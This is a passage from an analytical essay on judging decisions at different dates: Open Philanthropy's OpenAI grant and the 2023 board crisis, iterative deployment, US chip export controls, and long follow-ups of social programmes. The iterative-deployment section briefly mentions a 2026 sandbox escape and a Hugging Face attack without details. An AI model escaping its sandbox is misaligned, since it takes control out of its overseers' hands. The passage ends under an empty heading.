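The endorsement may have mattered more than the money, as Hoffman feared. One participant in a forum discussion of the grant thought that safety-minded people working at OpenAI had sped up AI by between six months and three years, though he didn't think the grant was why most of them were there. Another said the grant would be an amazingly good trade if it had made progress 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. Over 20 years, a 0.001 percent speedup saves less than two hours. Even six months is over two thousand times as long, so the verdict on the grant depends greatly on how many of those people it brought in.

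The benefit is no easier to measure. People close to the foundation have said that Karnofsky made room for discussions of safety and governance, but that they may not be free to give details. In July 2023, one observer thought the grant had been worthwhile, at least on the face of it, because OpenAI had just promised compute to its Superalignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later.

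### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined in 2021, voted for the removal. For a few days, the influence Open Philanthropy had sought looked very strong.

Supporters of the grant weren't sure what to think. On 18 November, one of them still called the grant a good bet and gave the time of his verdict as 5:36 p.m. He feared that Altman would start a less careful lab, or would return and remove the safety-minded directors. Another observer thought there was a substantial chance that the board had made a terrible blunder and some chance that it had made one of the best decisions ever.

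Altman returned five days after his removal, under pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Toner left the board. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that staff had backed Altman out of commitment to its mission. Former employees dispute this and point to financial incentives and internal distrust, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

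The crisis reduced what the grant could still achieve, because the safety-minded directors lost the contest over who ran the company. Any decisions that Karnofsky improved before 2021 still count in the grant's favour. The harms that Hoffman described, such as people joining OpenAI because of the endorsement, remained after the board seat was gone. As in the earlier case where a benefit wears off and the harm remains, the grant could have been good on balance in 2020 and harmful by 2024, though nobody has shown that it was good in 2020.

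Part of the blame may also belong to the board members who voted to remove Altman. They made a new decision six years after the grant, and they could have acted differently. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, whose vote did not depend on Open Philanthropy's seat. A defender of the grant can consistently say that getting influence was wise and that the board later used it badly.

### One employee's verdict from 2022 to 2026

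In 2022, while working at OpenAI, Jacob Hilton wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* to correct what he saw as errors about the company. Altman reviewed a draft. Hilton wrote that OpenAI's leaders cared about reducing existential risk, that many disagreements about its strategy were about facts, and that it was a great place to work on reducing that risk. He estimated that about 30 of its researchers worked on alignment and 100 on capabilities. He thought alignment deserved more, and he leaned towards slowing capabilities down, although he was very unsure.

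Hilton has revised his assessment three times. In December 2023, shortly after the board crisis, he called the post somewhat obsolete because OpenAI was by then saying more about its approach to safety. He thought the post had conveyed useful information, and mainly regretted mentioning the departures to Anthropic without discussing them adequately.

By May 2024 he had left the company and was more critical. He still thought most of his individual points had been true when he wrote them, but he was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about. He no longer endorsed the claim that disagreements were mainly about facts, and thought he might have overstated how good OpenAI was as a place to work on reducing risk. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He warned readers that the company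 and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

Hilton revised his view for two reasons. He learned something about 2022 that lowered his estimate of how sincere OpenAI's leaders had been at the time. The company also changed after 2022, which wouldn't make an accurate description from that year wrong. In 2024, he answered separately whether his claims had been true and what OpenAI had become.

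His case is also a reason to treat early verdicts from insiders with some caution. One reader of the original post worried that agreements not to criticise OpenAI kept well-informed people silent. If such agreements lapse or lose their force after a few years, the evidence will tend to become more negative over time even if the company doesn't change.

### Iterative deployment

By December 2025 Altman was calling iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever". He acknowledged that the strategy had been controversial at first, and wrote that it had become the industry standard.

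His verdict has some merit. Before ChatGPT, most people had no direct experience of a capable language model, and some people who worry about human extinction think the release made public debate about AI much saner. A product that is useful but visibly unreliable gives legislators and journalists something concrete to discuss. If OpenAI had kept its models private until they were far more capable, the public might have had much less time to respond.

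But wide adoption isn't evidence of safety, because companies also copy a strategy when it makes money. Hilton thought the release of GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial service had increased competition over language models, and that OpenAI hadn't predicted this but perhaps could have. If the releases drew rivals into a race, the public got used to AI earlier but also had less time before dangerous AI.

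The strategy also relies on each model being a good guide to the next. Conjecture argued that a capability that is harmless in one model may be dangerous in its successor, and that nobody has a theory for predicting which capabilities will become dangerous. Mowshowitz doubts the further assumption that people's savings, rights and basic needs will stay secure through the transition, giving society a stable position from which to adapt.

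Gradual public release also teaches a company little about dangers that appear before release, such as the Hugging Face attack and the sandbox escape of 2026. Neither objection covers this problem. Gradual release may still have helped indirectly, if experience with earlier products made OpenAI's staff quicker to notice and contain these failures.

### What would change minds by 2030

The baseline should be the easier part of the RLHF question to settle. Planning documents from Google, Microsoft and other companies could show whether they were close to releasing a similar chatbot in 2022. Christiano should accept a larger estimate of the acceleration if they had no such plans and no comparable training method, and Habryka should accept a smaller one if several were within a few months of releasing one.

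Christiano would also have to concede part of his argument if RLHF's successors stopped working on the most capable models and years of studying their failures had produced nothing better. Habryka's position would be hardest to defend if researchers could show that early work on RLHF had led to a safety method that outside evaluators trusted on AI able to do its own research. He could still reply that researchers would have developed the same method in time without the 2017 research, so the case against him would also need evidence of how much sooner that research made the method available.

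Supporters of iterative deployment should concede if the worst incidents up to 2030 come mostly from unreleased models, or from abilities that earlier releases showed no sign of. Critics should concede if investigators can identify serious failures that a company prevented because it had seen a milder version in a product. A long period without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the dispute, since both sides expect some dangerous systems to behave well for a while.

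Judging Open Philanthropy's grant requires a different kind of evidence, because most of what the board seat could achieve is in the past. Board minutes from 2017 to 2021 would help, as would accounts from directors who are free to speak. Hoffman would have reason to reconsider if this evidence showed that Karnofsky had changed an important decision and that the change outlasted the crisis of 2023. If defenders still can't name such a decision in 2030, thirteen years after the grant, their best remaining argument will be that the money made little difference.

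## Chip export controls, judged at different dates

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, citing national security. The decision's outcomes are unusually measurable because analysts count chips, score AI models and estimate smuggling. The controls look like a success, a failure or a mistake whose harm is still to come, depending on the measure and the year.

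Supporters of the controls mostly want a longer American lead in AI. A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful, as the leading lab does in Gan's model when it pauses alone. Figures on chips are evidence only about the lead, not about whether American labs would use it that way.

### Slow to take effect, slower to backfire

A ban on chip sales leaves a country with the chips it already has, but these gradually become too few and too old to train frontier models. If frontier training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, a cluster that can train a frontier model this year will supply about 22 percent of the compute needed next year and 5 percent the year after.

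Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, also kept finding chips it could legally sell to China. The 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which had slower connections but the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s before Washington restricted them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but plenty of fast memory, making it weak for training models but good for running finished ones. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted that chip too in April 2025.

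The delay is clearest with memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips and would run out in 2026. Someone judging the memory controls in 2025 would have seen Huawei's production grow and might have concluded that the controls had no effect.

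The controls take even longer to backfire by strengthening Chinese chipmakers. Chinese labs that can buy Nvidia chips have little reason to struggle with Huawei's, but controls push them towards Huawei, which gains money and demanding customers. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel", in which labs find faults in Huawei's chips and software, Huawei fixes them, and the better products attract more labs. The Chinese government can also pay for factories, and it launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. But Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, until after 2030.

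The controls should therefore do little at first and then slow Chinese AI. Whether they eventually do more harm than good depends on how large the backfire becomes.

### The same measures at four dates

Epoch AI measures the capability gap on a given day as the time since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. Its index combines results from many benchmarks. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. For late 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an Epoch AI comparison between one leading model from each country.

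Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on whether they count smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. ChinaTalk adds both smuggled and rented chips and gets more than an eighth.

| Date | Capability gap | China's share of compute | Chinese AI chips |
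|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 14 months | – | Two Huawei models in production since early 2024 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 less than 2 index points behind a US model released 11 days later | – | Huawei still relying on foreign parts |
| December 2025 | About 8 months | 5% owned, over 12% with smuggled and rented chips | 800,000 Ascends in the year, against 4.5 million Nvidia chips |
| Late 2026 | 6 to 7 months | – | 1.5 million Ascends in the year, with under 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output |

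### From the early verdicts to DeepSeek's R1

In May 2024 the controls could have looked like a success, because a Chinese model had only just overtaken GPT-4, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. But the controls probably explain little of that delay, because Chinese labs had been able to buy H800s until October 2023.

One early assessment looks more accurate in hindsight. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that smugglers were moving few chips but expected them to move many more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total smuggled through 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

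In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0. Grok 3, released the next month by Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 138.7 after using nearly ninety times as much training compute as R1, by Epoch AI's estimates. Critics concluded that the export controls had failed, since limiting a Chinese lab's chips seemed pointless if it could match an American lab with about a hundredth of the compute.

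Defenders replied that DeepSeek had used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In their view, R1 showed a gap in the first version of the controls but did not test the tighter version, which had not had time to work.

The reply is right about the chips, but it also means that the original rule did little for a year. It implies that Chinese labs would fall further behind as their H800s aged. That prediction looked fairly good in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. It looked weaker in 2026, when estimates of the gap mostly stayed between three and nine months. Defenders can point out that smuggled and rented chips kept replacing the old ones, but in that case the tighter rules hadn't been properly tested either.

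James Sanders, of the same think tank, offers another reading in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. Advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, while matching any given level of capability takes less and less. A country short of chips could therefore keep producing impressive models like R1 while remaining behind the frontier. If so, R1 shows that the controls didn't stop Chinese progress, but they could still have met the less strict test of keeping China behind.

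### The H200 sales that mostly didn't happen

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling it could slow China's drive for chip independence while newer chips stayed off limits. A rule the following January capped shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff.

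Beijing then blocked the imports. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

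Someone judging the H200 decision in May 2026 would have found almost no effect. Those 600,000 chips could still change that verdict, since they have about two thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year.

Beijing's refusal is stronger evidence about the original controls. Lifting a restriction didn't remove the motive it had created to favour domestic suppliers, so the backfire may be hard to undo. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) argues that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that Washington could withdraw access at any time. But the Chinese government had made chip-making a top priority for many years, as CEIAS notes, and might have favoured domestic suppliers anyway. The smuggling of American chips shows that Chinese companies themselves wanted them.

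### Late 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese labs could get around the controls by renting access to Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that this remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggling a further fifth.

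On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. Data centres now need an American licence to rent Chinese clients more than a certain amount of computing power (The Korea Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, 2026). Within weeks the president of Tencent said its model training would slow, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases. The effect came quickly because nobody can stockpile rented compute. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are thought to own large reserves of Nvidia chips, but smaller labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer.

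Tom's Hardware expects the capability gap to grow to as much as nine months. Even if it does, the chip rule may be only part of the reason, because American labs were also cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, at the same time.

Huawei can't make up the shortfall soon. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in Epoch's 2026 estimate, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Most of the rest use slower memory or stocks of foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

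### A success by one measure and a failure by another

Hindustan Times concludes that the new restrictions will have a severe effect but won't work for ever. It cites a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected a similar share of the high-end market as early as 2026.

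Those figures are poor evidence that the controls backfired, because market share doesn't measure production. If China stopped importing chips, domestic firms would have the whole market without making any more chips. Huawei can dominate at home and still produce less than a twenty-fifth of the computing power that Nvidia does. Market share does measure what Nvidia has lost. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm Bernstein predicts 8 percent for 2026, according to AP's *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By that measure, the controls have been harmful for years.

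Measures of capability also appear to conflict. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Both estimates could be right, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up.

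Gaps measured in months are also less reliable than they look. In December 2025 the best Chinese models were nearly nine index points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which corresponded to a gap of about eight months. In 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of eight points but only four months. The comparison is rough, since not every open-weight model is Chinese, but a similar gap in points corresponded to half as many months. Labs also release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst has to match a trailing model with the frontier model just above or below it, or fit smooth curves, and that the choice can lengthen or shorten the gap.

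### What unbroken controls would have done

The policy behind all these figures kept changing. Washington left the H800 on sale for a year and the H20 for longer. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and in the meantime smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China. It published worldwide licensing rules in January 2025 and abandoned them in May. In November 2025 it suspended a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year as part of a trade deal, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). It may even have left the rental route open on purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that doing so let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud firms and left it a threat to use later.

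These interruptions probably reduced the benefit of the controls more than they reduced the backfire. Each relaxation let Chinese labs restock, which postponed the shortage. Beijing still had reason to build its own chips, because it expected new restrictions.

In the invented example used with the earlier formula, a decision with a quick gain of 4 points and a slow loss of 10 turned harmful near year 4. If interruptions halve the gain but do not change the loss, it turns harmful after about 14 months. These numbers are not estimates for chips, but they show how a policy could fail when interrupted, yet work for years if governments applied it steadily.

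The controls were never held steady, so supporters can say that loopholes ruined a sound policy, while opponents can say that stricter rules would only have made China build faster. Detailed records of Chinese investment decisions would help settle this disagreement, especially if they showed companies or officials changing their plans after a particular American rule.

### The best case for each side

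Supporters can point first to the gap in compute, of which China owns a small and falling share. Much of China's apparent self-sufficiency has relied on foreign components. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The trouble that followed the rental rule suggests that a lack of compute was still holding Chinese labs back, and that earlier controls did less than they could have because so many chips got through.

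Opponents can reply that all this compute has produced a modest lead. The gap has averaged seven months, and the controls can't have added more than that unless China would otherwise have been ahead. Opponents can also argue that the United States has helped to create a competitor. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and gave early access to Huawei but not Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise by 60 percent that year. The need to replace American chips is also spurring China's makers of chip-making tools, according to American Affairs. If they succeed, Washington will lose its leverage over much more than AI.

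The supporters' argument is stronger for the next few years, and the opponents' may be stronger after that, so the verdict depends heavily on the critical date. Suppose that without controls Chinese firms would buy a fifth of Nvidia's output. In 2028 Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, would replace about a twentieth of the computing power lost to the controls. Epoch AI also sketches an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei produces 12 to 18 percent as much computing power as Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. That would replace 60 to 90 percent of the loss if Nvidia's output didn't grow between 2028 and 2030, and less if it did. Other Chinese chip makers would add to the total.

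On these assumptions, if dangerous AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, China will almost certainly have less compute than it would have had without the controls. By the mid-2030s, it could have more. If the critical date is as late as 2050, the verdict depends mainly on how much of its chip industry China would have built anyway.

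## Long follow-ups of social programmes and how often early results reverse

Some programmes in education, housing and crime prevention have been tested in randomised trials that followed people for years or decades, whereas no decision about AI has had a long experiment with a proper baseline. The results of three of the best-known trials supported different verdicts at different dates, though only one trial's results came close to switching between benefit and harm.

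### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial

Since 2005, Tennessee has offered a year of pre-kindergarten (pre-K) statewide to four-year-olds from low-income families. Each class has at most 20 children, with a licensed teacher and an assistant. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places and drew lots to decide whom to offer a place. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade, including 1,852 who had received an offer and 1,138 who had gone on a waiting list.

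At the end of the pre-K year, the programme looked like a clear success, especially in early literacy. Most of the gains had disappeared by the end of kindergarten, a year later. By third grade the children offered a place were behind in maths and science, and by sixth grade they were further behind. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the pre-K group did worse.

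| Subject | Third grade, effect of an offer | Sixth grade, effect of an offer | Sixth grade, effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 (could be chance) | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Maths | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

The effect of attending is larger because about a third of the waiting-list children got into the programme anyway, and 13 percent of those offered a place never went.

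The children offered a place also behaved worse. By sixth grade, 23 percent of them had broken school rules, against 19 percent of the others. They were also more likely to be in special education (12 percent against 8). That may not be a harm, because most pre-K classes were in elementary schools, where staff had an extra year to notice a child who needed help.

Dale Farran, one of the researchers, called the first results "alarming" when the team released them in 2015, according to The Hechinger Report's *A state-funded pre-K program led to significantly negative effects for kids*. But the early gains and later losses were measured on different tests. The gains come from individual tests of 1,076 children whose parents had agreed to them, and the losses from state exams that nearly all the children took. The researchers repeated the individual tests each year until third grade, when nearly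 all the effects were slightly negative, though most of these could be due to chance. The effect still most likely went from positive to negative, since the smaller group also did worse on the sixth-grade exams.

Durkin and colleagues explain fairly well why the gains disappeared. Pre-K mostly taught skills that children can finish learning, such as the letters of the alphabet, and the other children learned those in kindergarten. That doesn't explain why the pre-K group then fell behind. The researchers found no difference in the quality of the two groups' later schools and teachers. They speculate that 20 four-year-olds in one room need so much control from adults that they may not learn to control themselves.

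They also suspect that teaching open-ended skills such as vocabulary would make programmes' effects last longer, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024) compared open-ended skills with other skills six to twelve months after many programmes had ended, and found no sign that gains in the open-ended ones lasted longer.

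### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998, the US housing department ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity in five large cities. It involved about 4,600 families living in public housing in very poor areas. A lottery gave some of them vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty.

The slides *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility* list early experimental studies, from 2001, 2003 and 2011, that found no significant effect of moving to a better area on economic outcomes. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then used tax records to see how children who moved had done as adults. Those who had moved before they were 13 earned more than similar children whose families got no housing voucher, and were more likely to have gone to college and less likely to be single parents. Those who had moved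 as teenagers did slightly worse, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

The gains were steadily smaller for children who were older when they moved. Chetty and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of childhood years spent in a better neighbourhood matters.

The verdict changed because the children who gained most were the youngest when they moved, so they were the last to reach adulthood. The effect on any one child need not have changed sign. A child who moved at fifteen in 1996 was 24 in 2005 and probably had a job, while a child who moved at five was still at school. The first data on adult earnings therefore came from the older children, whom the move had, if anything, slightly harmed. An evaluator who assumed the same effect for the younger children would have predicted a loss instead of a gain, and a larger sample of teenagers would not have corrected the error.

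### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s, the physician Richard Clarke Cabot designed a programme to keep boys from poor families out of crime. His staff sorted boys aged 5 to 13 from two Massachusetts cities into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips and encouraged them to go to summer camps. The other boys got no special help. Wartime shortages cut the study from 650 boys to 506, and the programme ended in 1945.

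Researchers found no effect on crime in 1948, when 96 of the counselled boys and 92 of the others had been in court, and none in 1956. In the 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced nearly all the men again. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that the men who had been through the programme spoke well of it but had done worse than the others. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism or mental illness, to have heart trouble or high blood pressure, and to have died before 35. Among men with a conviction, those from the programme were more likely to have several.

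McCord later traced much of the harm to the summer camps, where boys may have picked up bad behaviour from one another. But counsellors chose which boys went to camp, and they may have sent the ones most likely to get into trouble.

For about forty years people cited the study as proof that a well-meant programme can do serious damage. Then *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) examined death records 72 years after the programme ended, when 446 of the 506 men had died. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many had died, at what age or from what kind of cause, and the researchers concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted.

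That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. Their central estimate is that the counselled men died at an 18 percent higher rate, with a range from 2 percent lower to 41 percent higher. That range is compatible with both no harm and substantial harm. The share of men who have died will also eventually be equal in both groups, because everyone dies. McCord counted deaths before age 35, whereas the later study's earliest cut-off is 40. Nobody has yet published results on whether the men's criminal records still differed in old age.

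The harm may also have been small or absent. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) mentions two criminologists who think the effects found in the 1970s were rather weak. It also cites a re-examination of the original data in which the boys without counsellors started out slightly better on 19 of 20 characteristics. However, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the counselled men did no better than the others on any outcome. If chance alone had produced the differences, some would probably have favoured the counselled men. But drinking, illness and early death tend to go together, so they are not independent evidence of harm.

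The verdict has gone from "no effect" to "harmful" to "unclear". Researchers never measured a benefit that later turned into a harm. The men thought well of the programme, but that is a different measure, and it comes from the same 1970s follow-up that showed the harm.

### How often effects fade and how often they reverse

An effect that shrinks by the same proportion every year approaches zero but never crosses it. Gains in cognitive skills from early education have mostly followed this pattern. Across 67 well-regarded programmes, they averaged 0.23 standard deviations at the end of the programme and then shrank geometrically. A programme becomes harmful only if it also has a second, slower effect in the opposite direction, such as the loss of self-control that Durkin and colleagues suspect. Fading is therefore not an early stage of reversal, and the frequency of one is a poor guide to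 the frequency of the other.

The early effects of social programmes very often fade. In *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues pooled randomised trials of educational programmes for children and teenagers. Effects on both social-emotional and cognitive skills faded, especially where the initial effects were large. Some of this fading is probably due to chance, since an unusually large first result is more likely to have been inflated by luck.

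*Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens after early effects fade. It gathers 497 estimates of how childhood programmes affected people as adults. The effects on children's skills had shrunk considerably within two years, and the adult effects averaged about +0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.09. The typical programme therefore seems to leave a very small benefit. If most programmes eventually did harm, the average should be negative.

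An average effect, however, doesn't show what share of programmes reversed. A hundred programmes with an effect of +0.04 each have the same average as ninety with +0.06 and ten with −0.14. Durkin and colleagues write that the effects of almost all early childhood programmes fade, and that theirs is the only study to show long-term negative effects. It is also the only randomised study of a statewide programme, so the reversal rate is one in one among such studies but one in a great many among early childhood programmes generally. Sign reversals in education look uncommon, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate a percentage.

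Early results still help predict later ones. In *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026) studied trials of a preschool maths course and found that the effect at the end strongly predicted the effect a year later. Effects faded faster at sites where children learned more in the following year, which fits the idea that children who didn't take the course catch up. The link is much looser over decades. Hart and colleagues found only some correspondence between a programme's first effects on children and its effects on them as adults.

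### Why the famous cases mislead

People retell reversals because they are surprising, and rarely mention more ordinary results, such as a reading course whose small effect shrank over time. If 5 programmes in 100 reversed, and the public heard about all of those but only a tenth of the rest, about a third of the programmes people had heard of would be reversals.

Some apparent reversals are also just noise. Suppose a programme's true long-run effect is +0.04 standard deviations, the average in the 2025 study, and a follow-up covers 1,100 people split evenly into two groups. The typical chance error would be about 0.06 standard deviations, so roughly one follow-up in four would show a negative effect even though the programme helps. Few of those results would be statistically significant, but a team that checks a dozen outcomes at several dates has many chances to find one that is.

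Other biases could hide real reversals. Long follow-ups are expensive, and most programmes never get one. The later findings from Massachusetts exist largely because McCord kept careful records for decades. A programme that succeeded at first and did harm fifteen years later would usually still be counted as a success. Funders are probably even less willing to revisit apparent failures, so late benefits like those of Moving to Opportunity may also go unnoticed.

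### What carries over to AI decisions

Tennessee's gains soon disappeared as the waiting-list children learned their letters too. Christiano similarly expected other companies to develop RLHF once it mattered commercially. If a decision only gives someone early what others will soon have anyway, its effect, good or bad, should shrink as the others catch up. Habryka's argument about RLHF therefore depends on a more lasting effect, such as a race that wouldn't otherwise have started.

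The men's fond memories of their counsellors suggest that people close to a decision can misjudge its results. Employees may sincerely believe that a safety programme is working and be wrong. Any surrogate, meaning an early measurement used in place of a later outcome, can also mislead.

The frequency of reversals among social programmes doesn't carry over to AI decisions, partly because each AI decision happens only once. Durkin and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.13 standard deviations because chance events in individual children's lives largely average out over a sample of 2,600, whereas a single lab or export rule gives no sample to average over.

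AI strategy decisions have no control group either. Even in trials, it is hard to keep the control group from getting the treatment. In a Boston lottery that Durkin and colleagues describe, 72 percent of the children who missed their first choice went to another of the city's pre-K programmes, and the two groups did equally well in third grade. That result is weak evidence about whether pre-K works, because most children in both groups attended it. With AI, other labs are almost fully exposed to the effects of one lab's decisions, since they could all read the research on RLHF and all felt the effects of ChatGPT.

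A programme can also change during a follow-up. Tennessee passed a law in 2016 that tied pre-K funding to quality, according to Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022). The first children in the trial had not yet reached sixth grade. By the time the sixth-grade results came out, the state had already tried to improve the programme they measured.

The verdict on Head Start, the federal preschool programme, has depended heavily on when it was judged. Durkin and colleagues cite a study of siblings born between 1976 and 1986, in which those who attended did better as adults than those who did not. When other researchers followed the same people for longer, the benefit shrank. Among children who attended in later years, the effects were mostly negative. The smaller benefit came from a longer follow-up, but the negative effects came from studying a different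 generation, who attended a different version of the programme and were compared against a different baseline.

AI changes much faster than preschools do. The first Tennessee children took seven years to get from pre-K to sixth grade, and seven years before late 2026, OpenAI was finishing the staged release of GPT-2. We can still judge an old AI decision soundly from a seven-year follow-up, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether to make the same choice again.

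Reversals may well be more common among AI decisions than in education, because AI decisions can provoke rivals to spend a decade building up their strength, while preschool programmes do not. China's support for its own chipmakers, which American export controls further encouraged, is the kind of slow opposing effect that a reversal requires. An early critical date would make a reversal less likely, because it would settle the outcome before the slower effect had time to overtake the faster one.

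## How to judge a decision before its effects are complete

Researchers examined the death records of the Massachusetts boys 72 years after their counselling ended. Anyone deciding whether to repeat an AI decision has to judge it much sooner, from what has happened so far. Economists have a formal method for this for programmes that affect many people, and parts of it also help with one-off decisions.

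### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and shows who took part in a programme, along with early measurements such as test scores, but the long-run outcome is still years away. The second includes both early measurements and long-run outcomes, but doesn't show who was in a programme.

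Call the long-run outcome Y, the early measurements S, and the characteristics people had beforehand X. The surrogate index is the average long-run outcome, in the second dataset, of people with given values of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers use the index to predict an outcome for everyone in the experiment, and then compare the two groups:

estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) in the programme − average of μ(S, X) outside it

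Suppose old school records show that a student's chance of finishing high school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

The prediction is right if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same characteristics X, nothing that affects the outcome also affects who gets the programme. Assigning places by lottery ensures this. Surrogacy means that, once researchers know S and X, knowing who was in the programme doesn't help them predict the outcome. It fails if smaller classes also make children more confident, and confidence helps them graduate without raising their scores. Comparability means that the early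 measurements predict the outcome equally well in both datasets. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who learns from informative advertisements that many people who click go on to buy. If the advertiser then uses clicks to predict sales from a clickbait advertisement, the prediction will be far too high.

### How well it has worked

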